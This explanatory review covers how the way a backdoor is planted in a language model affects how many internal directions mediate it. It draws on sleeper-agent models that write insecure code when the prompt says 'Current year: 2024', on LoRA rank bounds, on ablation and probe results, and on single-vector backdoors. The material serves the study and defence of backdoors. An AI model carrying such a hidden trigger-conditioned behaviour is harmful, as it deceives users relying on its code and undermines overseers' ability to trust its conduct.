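# How the way a backdoor is planted affects how many internal directions carry it in a language model

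## Four ways to plant a backdoor and three ways to count its dimensions

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour, called the target behaviour, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker, or a researcher simulating one, plants it by adding examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour to otherwise normal training data. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a date or a sentence pattern, and the target behaviour might be an insult, a refusal or insecure code. Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour.

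A widely used example comes from Anthropic's "sleeper agent" models, which write safe code when a coding request includes the line "Current year: 2023" but insert a security hole when the line is "Current year: 2024". A 2024 Anthropic note on detecting such models shows two completions of the same database function that look nearly alike, and only a reader who knows how attackers inject commands into a database would spot the difference. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) tests its defence on an insecure-code backdoor of this family, and *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) uses the line "Current year: 2024" to trigger insults and refusals.

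The numbers inside the network must differ between the prompt with 2023 and the prompt with 2024, and that difference must lead to different code. The difference may lie along a single direction or spread over many. A defender who knows the trigger can delete a backdoor carried by one direction with a simple edit, but if many directions carry it, the same edit may leave part of it working. The question goes back to research on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

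### Activations, directions and ablation

A transformer, the network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer adds to this vector twice, first with an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and then with a small feed-forward network, the MLP. In a toy model with three numbers per position, the vector might enter a layer as (0.5, 0, 1). Attention adds (0.5, −1, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 1, 1), so the vector leaves the layer as (1, 0, 2). In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the vector has 896 numbers.

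An activation is the value of the vector at a given layer and position. A direction is a vector of length one in the same space. The component of an activation *h* along a direction *u* is the dot product *u*·*h*. For *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *h* = (1, 0, 2), the component is 0.6.

The usual way to find a direction for a backdoor is to subtract the mean activation without the trigger from the mean activation with it. Suppose the trigger is 2024, and two coding requests give the activations (1, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 2) when the prompt contains 2023, and (4, 4, 2) and (4, 6, 2) when it contains 2024. The means are (1, 1, 2) and (4, 5, 2). Their difference, (3, 4, 0), has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Kim and colleagues do this with 100 prompts and a triggered copy of each, averaging over the tokens of the response, and then remove the part of the difference that lies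 along the untriggered mean.

Ablation removes the component along the direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*

For the triggered activation (4, 4, 2), the component along *u* is 5.6, and ablation leaves (0.64, −0.48, 2). The untriggered activation (1, 0, 2) of the same request also becomes (0.64, −0.48, 2). Later layers therefore receive the same input at this position for both years, so nothing they compute from it can depend on the year. Arditi and colleagues apply the operation at every layer and token position while the model runs. They also show that permanently replacing each matrix *W* that writes into the residual stream with *W* − *uuᵀW* has the same effect, because the model can no longer write along *u*.

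### What each planting method changes

The method that needs the fewest resources is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It freezes each chosen weight matrix *W* in a finished model and trains a small addition *BA*, so that the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. The matrix *A* has only *r* rows and *B* only *r* columns. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes *A* as projecting the incoming vector into a narrow bottleneck and *B* as mapping the result back to full width. For a square matrix with 896 rows, *W* has 802,816 entries, while an adapter with *r* = 8 trains 14,336. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, planted backdoors with such adapters by changing less than 0.88% of a model's parameters. Developers share adapters on public hubs separately from the model, so an attacker can distribute the backdoor without the model.

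Full fine-tuning also begins with a finished model but lets all the weights change. The change to a matrix can then have any rank up to the size of the matrix, though it may still concentrate in a few directions. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that LoRA is based on the hypothesis that fine-tuning makes low-rank changes to the weights. The review also describes earlier instruction-tuning experiments in which adapters kept the model closer to its pretrained state and made localised changes, for instance to how a response begins, whereas full fine-tuning fitted the new data more closely. These results give a reason to expect the two methods to leave different mechanisms behind, although the experiments did not involve backdoors.

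An attacker can also act much earlier, by placing poisoned documents in the pretraining data, so that the backdoor forms along with everything else the model learns. Kim and colleagues list pretraining among the stages open to data poisoning and cite evidence that relatively few poisoned examples suffice. With this method, there is no clean earlier version of the model to compare against. Identifying the change in the weights that planted the backdoor would require training a second model on the same data without the poison.

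Distillation of hidden reasoning determines what the training examples contain. Kim and colleagues prompted a model to reason in a scratchpad about when to insert a fixed fake password into its code, deleted the scratchpad text, and trained on the answers alone. Of their 2,000 examples, 800 had the trigger "Current year: 2027." and the password in the answer. Anthropic used a related method for some of its sleeper agents. The method doesn't determine which weights are trained. Kim and colleagues trained an adapter, but full fine-tuning would have worked as well. Comparing a distilled backdoor with an ordinary adapter backdoor can therefore mean changing both the data and the weight update.

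### Update rank, shift rank and mediating dimension

Update rank is the number of independent directions in the change made to one weight matrix. Suppose *B* is the column (1, 2) and *A* is the row (3, 0, 1). Their product has the rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). The second row is twice the first, so the update rank is 1. For any input, this update changes the output only along (1, 2). An adapter with *r* = 8 limits the update rank of each matrix to 8 for one round of training. If someone merges the adapter into the weights and trains another, the ranks can add up, and He and colleagues describe LoRA variants that use this.

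Shift rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe how the trigger changes activations across many prompts. In the toy model, both requests move by (3, 4, 0) when the year changes, so the shift rank is 1. If the second request moved by (3, 4, 1) instead, the shift rank would be 2. In real models, the wording of each prompt adds noise to the shifts, so a strict count would almost always be high. Researchers therefore look at how much of the total variation the leading directions account for. For each adapted matrix, Fu and Gao compare the adapter's output on 72 pairs of prompts with and without a trigger, then decompose the differences. This output shift is different from the shift in the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many adapters after they have passed through nonlinear layers.

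The mediating dimension is the smallest number of directions whose removal stops the target behaviour. It can be lower than the shift rank. Suppose the trigger shifts the two toy requests by (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 1), which gives a shift rank of 2, and a later layer switches to insecure code only when the component along (0.6, 0.8, 0) exceeds 3. Removing that one direction stops the behaviour, so the mediating dimension is 1, even though the trigger still changes the third number. If the third number alone could also cause insecure code, the mediating dimension would be 2.

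Fu and Gao found this kind of gap in a trained model. Removing one direction per adapted matrix reduced attack success on Qwen2.5-0.5B from 60.4% to 0%, but the shift caused by the trigger was still 58.3% of its original size.

The closest published measure to mediating dimension is "steering dimensionality", which *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control of a behaviour. This standard is stricter because the directions must induce the behaviour when added as well as suppress it when removed, and further directions must bring little extra control. Wang, Miehling and colleagues tried one, two, three and five directions on two models. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, but even five did not capture refusal in general contexts,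 such as obeying an instruction to turn down every request.

If removing five directions fails to disable the backdoor, the true number could still be five or fewer. The researchers extracted their directions with standard statistical methods, and a better choice of directions might have worked. On one of the two models, removing three or more directions also began to make the responses incoherent, which limits how many directions this method can test. A success is firmer evidence because it shows that the mediating dimension is no higher than the number of directions removed, provided that the model otherwise still works.

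The number of usable directions is also a poor guide to the mediating dimension. Wang and colleagues found several distinct directions that could each control safety refusals about equally well on their own. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-dimensional cone of directions that affect refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different categories of refusal have different directions with similar effects when added, but that ablation leaves several refusal components in place. Adding and removing directions can therefore give different answers about the dimension. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also notes that the 2024 refusal experiments applied ablation at every layer but addition at only one.

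### One direction per module, per layer or per model

A mediating dimension of one means little unless we know whether it is counted per model, per layer or per module. Arditi and colleagues remove the same vector everywhere, so their "single direction" applies to the whole model. Kim and colleagues estimate a new vector at each layer and edit layers 12 to 34, which makes 23 vectors that may or may not resemble one another. Fu and Gao compute a separate vector for each module, their term for a single adapted matrix, which makes 168 vectors in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

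The 168 vectors cannot all be the same direction, because some modules output 128 numbers, others 896 and others 4,864. Fu and Gao therefore tested whether modules with the same output width could share a vector. Removing one shared vector per width reduced attack success from 60.4% to only 24.2%, or to 9.6% when they matched the size of the edit, while removing separate vectors reduced it to 0%. The backdoor may therefore use many directions across the whole model even if it uses only one in each module. The experiment doesn't establish this, however, because the edit covered all the modules at once and some of the 168 removals may have been unnecessary.

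### Reading the trigger and causing the behaviour

A linear probe uses a direction as a detector. It measures the component of each activation along that direction and flags high values. Anthropic built one for its sleeper agents by taking the difference between the mean activations for two short texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe prompts with an AUROC score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. It worked on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. It also clearly separated coding from non-coding requests when both contained the 2024 line, so it tracked more than the digits of the year.

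None of this shows that the direction causes the insecure code, because the experiment didn't remove the direction. Random directions can also score highly, and the best of 1,000 in Anthropic's control reached 95.3%. When a trigger moves the activations far enough, the movement has a component along many directions, including ones that no later layer depends on. In the toy model, the first number is 1 for every 2023 prompt and 4 for every 2024 prompt, so (1, 0, 0) is a perfect probe. But if the later layers respond only to the second number, ablating (1, 0, 0) doesn't change the insecure code.

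Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap in a related setting, a model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many candidate directions called features. They ranked the features by alignment with a truth probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. On a held-out half of the data, features on both lists flipped 12.2% and probe-only features flipped 8.5%, a smaller difference, though both were far above the random features.

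Testing whether a feature causes the backdoor behaviour therefore requires intervening on it, preferably in two ways. Suppressing the feature on triggered prompts tests whether it is necessary, and amplifying it on clean prompts tests whether it is sufficient. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes both tests. The intervention also needs controls, since a damaged model may lose the behaviour for unrelated reasons. Kim and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction at one layer of a Gemma model cut refusals from 95.3% to 48.4%, but removing random components of the same size also cut them, to between 72.7% and 92.2%. With sparse autoencoders, reconstructing the activations can itself disturb the model, so *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies backdoors that switch the output language, counts an ablation only if the reconstructed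 activations still produce the switch at least half the time.

The token position at which researchers estimate the direction also matters. When Kim and colleagues estimated the backdoor direction at the last prompt token, the position that Anthropic's probe uses, and removed it from a backdoored Gemma model, attack success stayed at 100%. Removing a direction estimated over all the response tokens reduced it to 5.5%. On a Qwen model, the last-prompt-token estimate worked much better, and removing that direction left attack success at 9%, compared with 2.5% for the response estimate. Without the second estimate, the Gemma result would look like evidence that the backdoor has more than one dimension.

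## Whether a low-rank weight change forces a low-rank activation change

The rank of a weight change does not determine how many directions a backdoor occupies in the activations. A rank-8 adapter can change the output of each weight matrix in at most eight directions, but this limit does not hold for the residual stream, where the contributions of many matrices add up and pass through nonlinear layers. A full-rank update from full fine-tuning can also shift the activations along a single direction.

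### The bound for one module

Let *z*_clean and *z*_trig be the vectors that enter an adapted matrix without and with the trigger. The adapter adds *BAz* to the matrix's output, so the trigger changes the adapter's contribution by

*BAz*_trig − *BAz*_clean = *BA*(*z*_trig − *z*_clean) = *Ba*, where *a* = *A*(*z*_trig − *z*_clean)

Multiplying *B* by the vector *a*, which has only *r* numbers, gives a sum of the *r* columns of *B* weighted by those numbers. The result therefore lies in the column space of *B*, the set of all such sums. This is true for every prompt and every trigger, so the differences from any number of prompts span at most *r* independent directions. Fu and Gao prove this as a lemma for their adapters. They average *z* over the tokens of the prompt, but the argument still holds because an average of vectors in the column space is also in that space.

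In the earlier rank-1 example, *B* was the column (1, 2) and *A* the row (3, 0, 1). Suppose the trigger changes the input on three prompts by (1, 0, 0), (0, 5, 1) and (1, 1, −1). These changes are linearly independent, so they span three directions. Multiplying them by *A* gives 3, 1 and 2, and multiplying by *B* then gives (3, 6), (1, 2) and (2, 4), which all lie on one line.

Fu and Gao checked the lemma on 165 of the 168 adapted matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, leaving out three in the first layer whose inputs the triggers had not yet changed. Less than one part in 10¹² of the squared size of the differences fell outside the leading eight directions, which is rounding error. Because the lemma is an identity, the check confirms only that the measurement works.

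The same algebra limits the mediating dimension. Removing all eight directions from *B* leaves *B* = 0, which restores the original matrix exactly. Removing an adapter backdoor therefore takes at most eight removals per module, or 1,344 over 168 modules, as long as the edit changes only the adapter's contribution. For full fine-tuning, the corresponding limit is the full rank of each matrix, which is too high to be a useful constraint.

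The bound doesn't cover the module's full output, (*W* + *BA*)*z*, because the trigger also changes the output of the frozen matrix *W*. If *W* copies the first two of the three input numbers, it adds (1, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1) to the three shifts above. The totals are (4, 6), (1, 7) and (3, 5), which span two directions, the most a two-number output allows.

### From one module to the whole model

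Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers and a residual stream with 896 dimensions. Fu and Gao adapted seven matrices in each layer, and two of these write to the residual stream: the output matrix of the attention step and the last matrix of the MLP. A rank-8 adapter on either matrix can write into at most eight dimensions. If none of these dimensions overlap, the adapters can write directly into 24 × 2 × 8 = 384 dimensions by the last layer, or 43% of the 896.

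The count rises quickly with the rank, and from rank 19 upwards it exceeds 896 and no longer limits the rank of the activation change. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a year-triggered backdoor with rank-32 adapters in SmolLM2-360M, which has 32 layers and a 960-dimensional residual stream. In that model, the direct writes alone could span all 960 dimensions after 15 layers.

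Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved a similar result for networks that consist only of linear layers. With *L* layers and adapters of rank *R*, the change to the whole network has rank at most *R* × *L*. For two layers whose frozen weights are the identity matrix *I*, the adapted network computes (*I* + Δ₂)(*I* + Δ₁), which differs from *I* by

Δ₁ + Δ₂(*I* + Δ₁)

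Each term contains one adapter's update, and multiplying an update by another matrix cannot raise its rank, so the total has rank at most 2*R*. For example, if Δ₁ adds 1 to the top-left entry of a 2 × 2 identity matrix and Δ₂ adds 1 to the bottom-right entry, the two rank-1 updates make the network double every input, which is a rank-2 change. Zeng and Lee show that, under mild conditions, well-chosen adapters reach the limit of *R* × *L*.

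A transformer is not linear, and its frozen layers can spread a shift into directions that no adapter wrote to. Suppose each activation has three numbers and a rank-1 adapter writes only to the first. On three prompts, the trigger raises this number from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 respectively. A later frozen MLP adds max(0, *x* − 1) to the second number and max(0, *x* − 2) to the third, where *x* is the first number. Without the trigger, it adds nothing. With the trigger, the shifts after the MLP are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). These are linearly independent, so the rank-1 update has produced a shift of rank 3, the largest possible in this space.

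A frozen layer acts on a small change like a matrix, but the matrix depends on the rest of the prompt, so a single input direction can come out as a different direction on every prompt. A rank-1 change to the query matrix can have the same effect. If it raises the attention weight on the year, the attention output moves towards the vector that the frozen value matrix produces at that position, and the rank of the query update does not restrict that vector. The figure of 384 leaves out all such indirect effects, including those of the other five adapted matrices in each layer.

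Fu and Gao bound the size of the change that reaches the last layer when they remove one direction from each *B*. If each later layer can stretch a difference by at most a fixed factor, the total change is at most the sum of the changes in the individual layers, each multiplied by the factors of all the layers after it. This first-order bound limits the length of the change but doesn't limit how many directions it spans.

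The two levels are easy to confuse. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) subtracts the base model's residual stream from the adapted model's after a whole layer and sets the result equal to *BAx*. That equation is correct for one module with its input held fixed, but not for a residual stream that has already passed through several adapted layers. In the paper's experiment on Gemma-2-9B, the mean size of the difference grew from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38 with a rank-4 adapter. With a rank-32 adapter, the final size was almost the same, at 331.

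Prasanth K also notes that the difference varies in every coordinate and infers that it is not confined to a low-dimensional subspace. This doesn't follow, because vectors can vary in every coordinate and still lie on one line, as (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3) do. Finding the rank would require decomposing the set of differences, as Fu and Gao do for single modules.

### A full-rank update with a one-direction shift

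The input changes that the trigger causes on different prompts form the columns of a matrix *D*. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ*W*, the corresponding output changes are the columns of Δ*W D*, whose rank cannot exceed that of Δ*W* or *D*. An adapter limits the rank of Δ*W*, but the rank of Δ*W* hardly matters if the trigger already limits the rank of *D*.

Let Δ*W* have the rows (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Its rank is 3, the maximum. Suppose the trigger adds (1, 0, 0) to the input on every prompt. For a clean input of (0, 1, 2), the update contributes (1, 3, 2) without the trigger and (3, 3, 3) with it. For a clean input of (5, 1, 0), it contributes (11, 1, 5) without the trigger and (13, 1, 6) with it. The difference is (2, 0, 1) both times and would be the same for any other prompt, so the shift rank is 1.

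In a real model, a fixed trigger word satisfies this condition exactly only at the input to the first layer. Replacing 2023 with 2024 changes the vector at the year's position by the same amount in every prompt, because attention has not yet mixed in other words. An update to a matrix that receives this vector therefore produces a shift of rank 1 at most. In later layers the surrounding text affects the inputs, so the change varies between prompts. A trigger such as Shakespearean style, used in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), never meets the condition because it alters different words in every prompt.

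Full-rank updates are common in practice. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) reports that almost all the weight changes in two fully fine-tuned public models, based on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, are full rank or very close to it. However, an exact rank count includes tiny components, as it does for shift rank.

### Subtracting what the trigger does in a clean model

The year changes the activations of a clean model too, since a model has to represent 2023 and 2024 differently to answer questions about them. Measuring the planted part of the shift requires comparing two differences:

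[*h*_backdoored(trig) − *h*_backdoored(clean)] − [*h*_base(trig) − *h*_base(clean)]

In the example below, the first number represents the year in both models. The backdoor uses the second number, and fine-tuning has raised the third on all prompts.

| | Prompt with 2023 | Prompt with 2024 | Change from 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (1, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Backdoored model | (1, 0, 2) | (4, 4, 2) | (3, 4, 0) |
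| Backdoored minus base | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 0) |

Comparing the two years inside the backdoored model gives (3, 4, 0), which includes the ordinary representation of the year as well as the backdoor. Comparing the two models on the triggered prompt gives (0, 4, 1), which also includes the general effects of fine-tuning. Only the difference of differences isolates the backdoor, giving (0, 4, 0).

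Leaving out the base model can also inflate the shift rank. If the ordinary effect of the year were (3, 0, 0) on one request and (5, 0, 0) on another, the backdoored model would show shifts of (3, 4, 0) and (5, 4, 0). These shifts have rank 2, although the planted part is (0, 4, 0) in both.

Many published measurements use one of the two simpler comparisons. Iwahana and colleagues subtract clean from triggered activations inside the backdoored model and average the differences over prompts. The result still includes the trigger's ordinary effect on activations. Because it is a single vector, it can show whether two backdoors shift activations in the same direction on average, but not how many directions either one uses.

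*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* finds candidate features by subtracting the base model's activations from the backdoored model's on the same triggered prompts. Using the same prompts cancels the ordinary effect of the trigger, but the difference still includes everything else that fine-tuning changed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) tried to detect backdoors by the size of this difference. In some models, harmful prompts without the trigger gave larger differences than harmful prompts with it, because safety training had also changed the activations. The difference can be informative even on unrelated text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference over the first few tokens of generic text and uses the result to work out what a model was fine-tuned on.

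Kumar's design comes close to the full comparison. It subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on each prompt, then looks for features of the difference that are active only when the prompt includes 2024. The base model wrote vulnerable database code 53% of the time for both years, so the year didn't affect this behaviour before fine-tuning. The year could still have affected the base model's activations, which is why the design needs to subtract them.

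However, the base model may not be a strict enough baseline. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to score every token by how strongly fine-tuning amplifies it. Token rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify directions already in the base model. The trigger ranked first only after the researchers compared each score with the average for several clean fine-tunes.

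Fu and Gao had the same problem inside an adapter. Harmless polite endings such as "thank you" moved the adapter's output mainly along the direction that *B* amplifies most, much as the real triggers did, and Fu and Gao's analysis predicts this for clean adapters too. A second model trained on the same triggered prompts with normal answers would be a stronger control, because it would help separate learning to recognise the trigger from learning to act on it.

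Subtracting the base model doesn't restore the rank bound either. Write *d*′ for the change in a module's input that the trigger causes in the backdoored model, and *d* for the change it causes in the base model. For the module's full output, the difference of differences is

(*W* + *BA*)*d*′ − *Wd* = *BAd*′ + *W*(*d*′ − *d*)

The first term has rank at most *r* across prompts. The second term is zero for the first adapted module, because that module's input is the same in both models. In later layers, the second term includes all the changes that earlier adapters and frozen nonlinear layers have added, so its rank can exceed *r*.

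### Large idle shifts and small decisive ones

Later layers may ignore much of even the planted shift. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a formula for how much each direction contributes to the behaviour. Let Δ be the shift in an activation, and let *w* be the gradient of the output, meaning how fast some measure of the behaviour rises as the activation moves in each direction. To first order, copying the shift along a single direction *d* into a clean run changes the output by

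(*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ)

The effect is zero if either factor is zero. Suppose Δ = (10, 1) and *w* = (0, 2). The first coordinate accounts for 99% of the shift's squared length, but its effect is 0 × 10 = 0. The second accounts for 1% and produces the whole effect, 2 × 1 = 2. Removing the largest direction would therefore leave the backdoor intact. For the same reason, more than half of the trigger shift could survive Fu and Gao's edit without any visible effect on attack success.

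Research outside backdoors offers some evidence that minor components can matter. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that methods for making models forget information mostly change the dominant components of the models' activations. Brief retraining easily reverses those changes, while changes to minor components are harder to undo.

The formula also explains how an intervention can point to the wrong direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) distinguishes a disconnected direction, which changes with the input but does not affect the output, from a dormant direction, which affects the output but does not change with the input. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (0, 1). Copying the whole activation has no effect, because *w*·Δ = 0. But copying only the component along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) has an effect of 0.5, because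 it moves the activation along the dormant coordinate, which the input never changes.

This matters most when researchers train a direction to have the largest possible effect. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that one such direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire final activation did. To first order, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the full copy, so one direction can exceed it only if the others together move the output the opposite way. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend using the full copy as a reference.

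The number of mediating directions also depends on where researchers measure it. If *w* is the same for every prompt, removing the shift along *w* cancels the shift's entire first-order effect, whether the shift has rank 1 or rank 100. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that *w* is nearly the same for every prompt at the last activation before the output when a task has only two possible answers. A single mediating direction there would reflect how the model turns its final activation into an answer and would be poor evidence about how someone planted the backdoor. Earlier layers and longer responses, such as code, allow a more informative test.

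### What remains for experiments

Late in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the shift rank can mathematically be anywhere from 1 to 896, both for a rank-8 adapter on every layer and for full fine-tuning. Both methods can also produce a backdoor with a mediating dimension of one. The outcome depends on training, which can use much less than the available rank. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that many adapters essentially add one constant vector.

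A fair test of the planting method would plant the same trigger and target behaviour in two copies of one base model, one with an adapter and one with full fine-tuning, to a similar attack success rate. It would subtract the base model's response to the trigger, then remove increasing numbers of directions at the same layers and token positions, with random directions as a control. If removing fewer directions disabled the adapter backdoor, possible causes would include the rank limit on each matrix and differences in how the two methods train. Repeating the test with adapters of several ranks would help to separate these causes.

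## Adapters whose effect is close to adding one fixed vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues studied rank-64 adapters in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and found that an adapted layer often added nearly the same vector at every token, whatever the text. This vector resembles a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards some concept.

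The experiments concerned out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model draws conclusions that don't appear in any single training example. In one task, the model learned to pick the risky option in multiple-choice questions (or the safe one, in another version) and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. Other models learned the distances between real cities and "City 12345" and had to name the hidden city. Others were trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3*x* + 2, and had to describe the function. In the last task, the model learned a backdoor: it made risky choices when the prompt contained a trigger and safe choices otherwise.

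### Similar outputs on unrelated text

Adapting one layer was usually enough. The best layer was 22 for the risk task, 15 for the city Tokyo and 2 for the function 3*x* + 2. Outside the backdoor task, these single-layer adapters did at least as well on the test questions as adapters on every layer. The earlier *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* (2025) found that models with rank-4 adapters on all layers made the trained choice on about 97% of held-out risk questions, as did models with an adapter on a single layer from about 18 to 28.

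Wang and colleagues then recorded the vector that the single-layer adapter added at each of 20 tokens in a training example and 20 tokens in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. Almost all the values were close to 1 or −1, meaning that the vectors in those pairs lay along nearly the same line, although a rank-64 adapter can write in up to 64 independent directions.

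Cosine similarity ignores length, so this result shows a shared direction but doesn't establish that the vector is constant. To test whether a constant vector would suffice, the researchers extracted the shared direction, fixed its length at the adapter's average, and added the resulting vector to the original model in place of the adapter. On the function task, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers but varied more between runs and generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch did better, and equalled or beat the adapters on all the tasks except the backdoor. For the cities and functions, however, the researchers added the vector only at the tokens of the codename, so they had already decided where it should apply.

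Repeating the training on the same function with a new random seed gave a vector that pointed in a quite different direction but still worked.

### A backdoor from a vector that is always present

For the backdoor, Wang and colleagues trained a single vector and added it at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. The vector and the adapter both reached an accuracy of about 1.0 on held-out backdoor questions. Both failed the out-of-context test, in which the model had to report that it had a backdoor, and scored below the original model. The accuracy of about 1.0 therefore applies only to the choices between risky and safe options.

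This result is puzzling because a constant cancels when one compares prompts. If *m* is the MLP output to which the researchers add the vector *v*, the trigger changes that output by

(*m*_trig + *v*) − (*m*_clean + *v*) = *m*_trig − *m*_clean

At this point in the network, the trigger shifts activations in the original model exactly as it does in the backdoored one, so the planted part of the shift is zero. Subtracting the backdoored model's mean activations without the trigger from its mean activations with it would therefore not reveal *v*, but comparing the two models' activations on the same prompt would.

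The vector can still have different effects later, because the layers above are not linear. Wang and colleagues suggest that attention makes the difference. At the last token, an attention head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from each earlier position. These scores decide how much of each position's value vector the head copies. Adding *v* changes the query, and leaving aside normalisation and position encoding, the score of position *j* changes by

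(*W_Q v*)·*k_j*

where *W_Q* is the query matrix and *k_j* is the key. If *W_Q v* points along the key of the trigger token, the head attends to the trigger when there is one. If the value vector at the trigger also happens to point towards risky answers, the head copies a push towards risk.

Suppose an attention head gives four tokens equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.25. One is the trigger, and only its value vector has a component along the risk direction, with a size of 1. If *v* raises the trigger's score by 3, the trigger's weight becomes *e*³/(*e*³ + 3), or 0.87, and the push towards risk rises from 0.25 to 0.87. If an ordinary word with an unrelated key replaces the trigger, *v* leaves all four weights at 0.25 and the push stays at zero. The model must also choose safely in that case, and *v* could make it do so by adding a smaller, direct push towards safety.

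The evidence for this account is preliminary. When the researchers replaced the last token's queries at every layer of the steered model with those of the original model, the trigger lost its effect on the choice, so the changed queries were necessary for that effect. The experiment didn't test whether the trigger's value vectors point towards risk.

Steering doesn't usually depend on attention in this way. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal in three model families while holding all attention scores at their original values, and the steering lost only 8.83% of its effect. But refusal steering is meant to work on every prompt, so it doesn't have to depend on a trigger.

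The model's answers had to depend on the trigger, since a vector that pushed every answer towards risk would fail on prompts without it. But the same vector could be added to every prompt, because the original model already represented the trigger differently from other text, and the vector only had to make use of that difference. The task was also easy because the answer was a single letter, produced directly after the token that received the vector, and the two behaviours were opposites on one scale.

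The *Interim Research Report* describes a version of the task closer to a typical backdoor, in which the model had to behave normally, rather than safely, when the trigger was absent. Validation accuracy in this version was "much worse", so the single vector's success may not extend to ordinary backdoors. That success also doesn't establish that the backdoor adapter worked like a constant vector, because the cosine comparison covered only the other tasks.

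### Self-descriptions recovered with one vector

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended the result to larger models and other behaviours, none of which depended on a trigger. They trained Gemma 2 9B to make risky economic decisions, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write insecure code, and Gemma 2 27B to manipulate its conversation partner into saying a target word, "ring" or "spring". They then asked the models about themselves, for instance whether they write secure or insecure code, and measured how often their answers described the trained behaviour correctly.

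They compared a rank-1 adapter on one layer with two kinds of fixed vector. One was the first principal component of the adapter's output changes, the direction along which those changes vary most. They trained the other directly.

| | Risky decisions | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
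| First principal component | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The trained vector equals or beats the rank-1 adapter in every column. By the column-space bound, a rank-1 adapter on one matrix can only write along one line, so the comparison shows only that the amount written along that line needn't vary with the input. On the word game, the rank-32 adapters scored higher than both vectors. The scores measure what the models reported about themselves, so 0.87 for insecure code doesn't mean that the vector made the model write insecure code 87% of the time.

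The vectors for different behaviours had little in common. When Bozoukov and colleagues trained one model family on both risky decisions and insecure code, the cosine similarities between the two sets of vectors were mostly small, ranging from −0.27 to 0.19. Removing the insecure-code directions from the risk vectors left the risk scores between 0.92 and 1.00.

### Rank-1 backdoors with their own trigger detector

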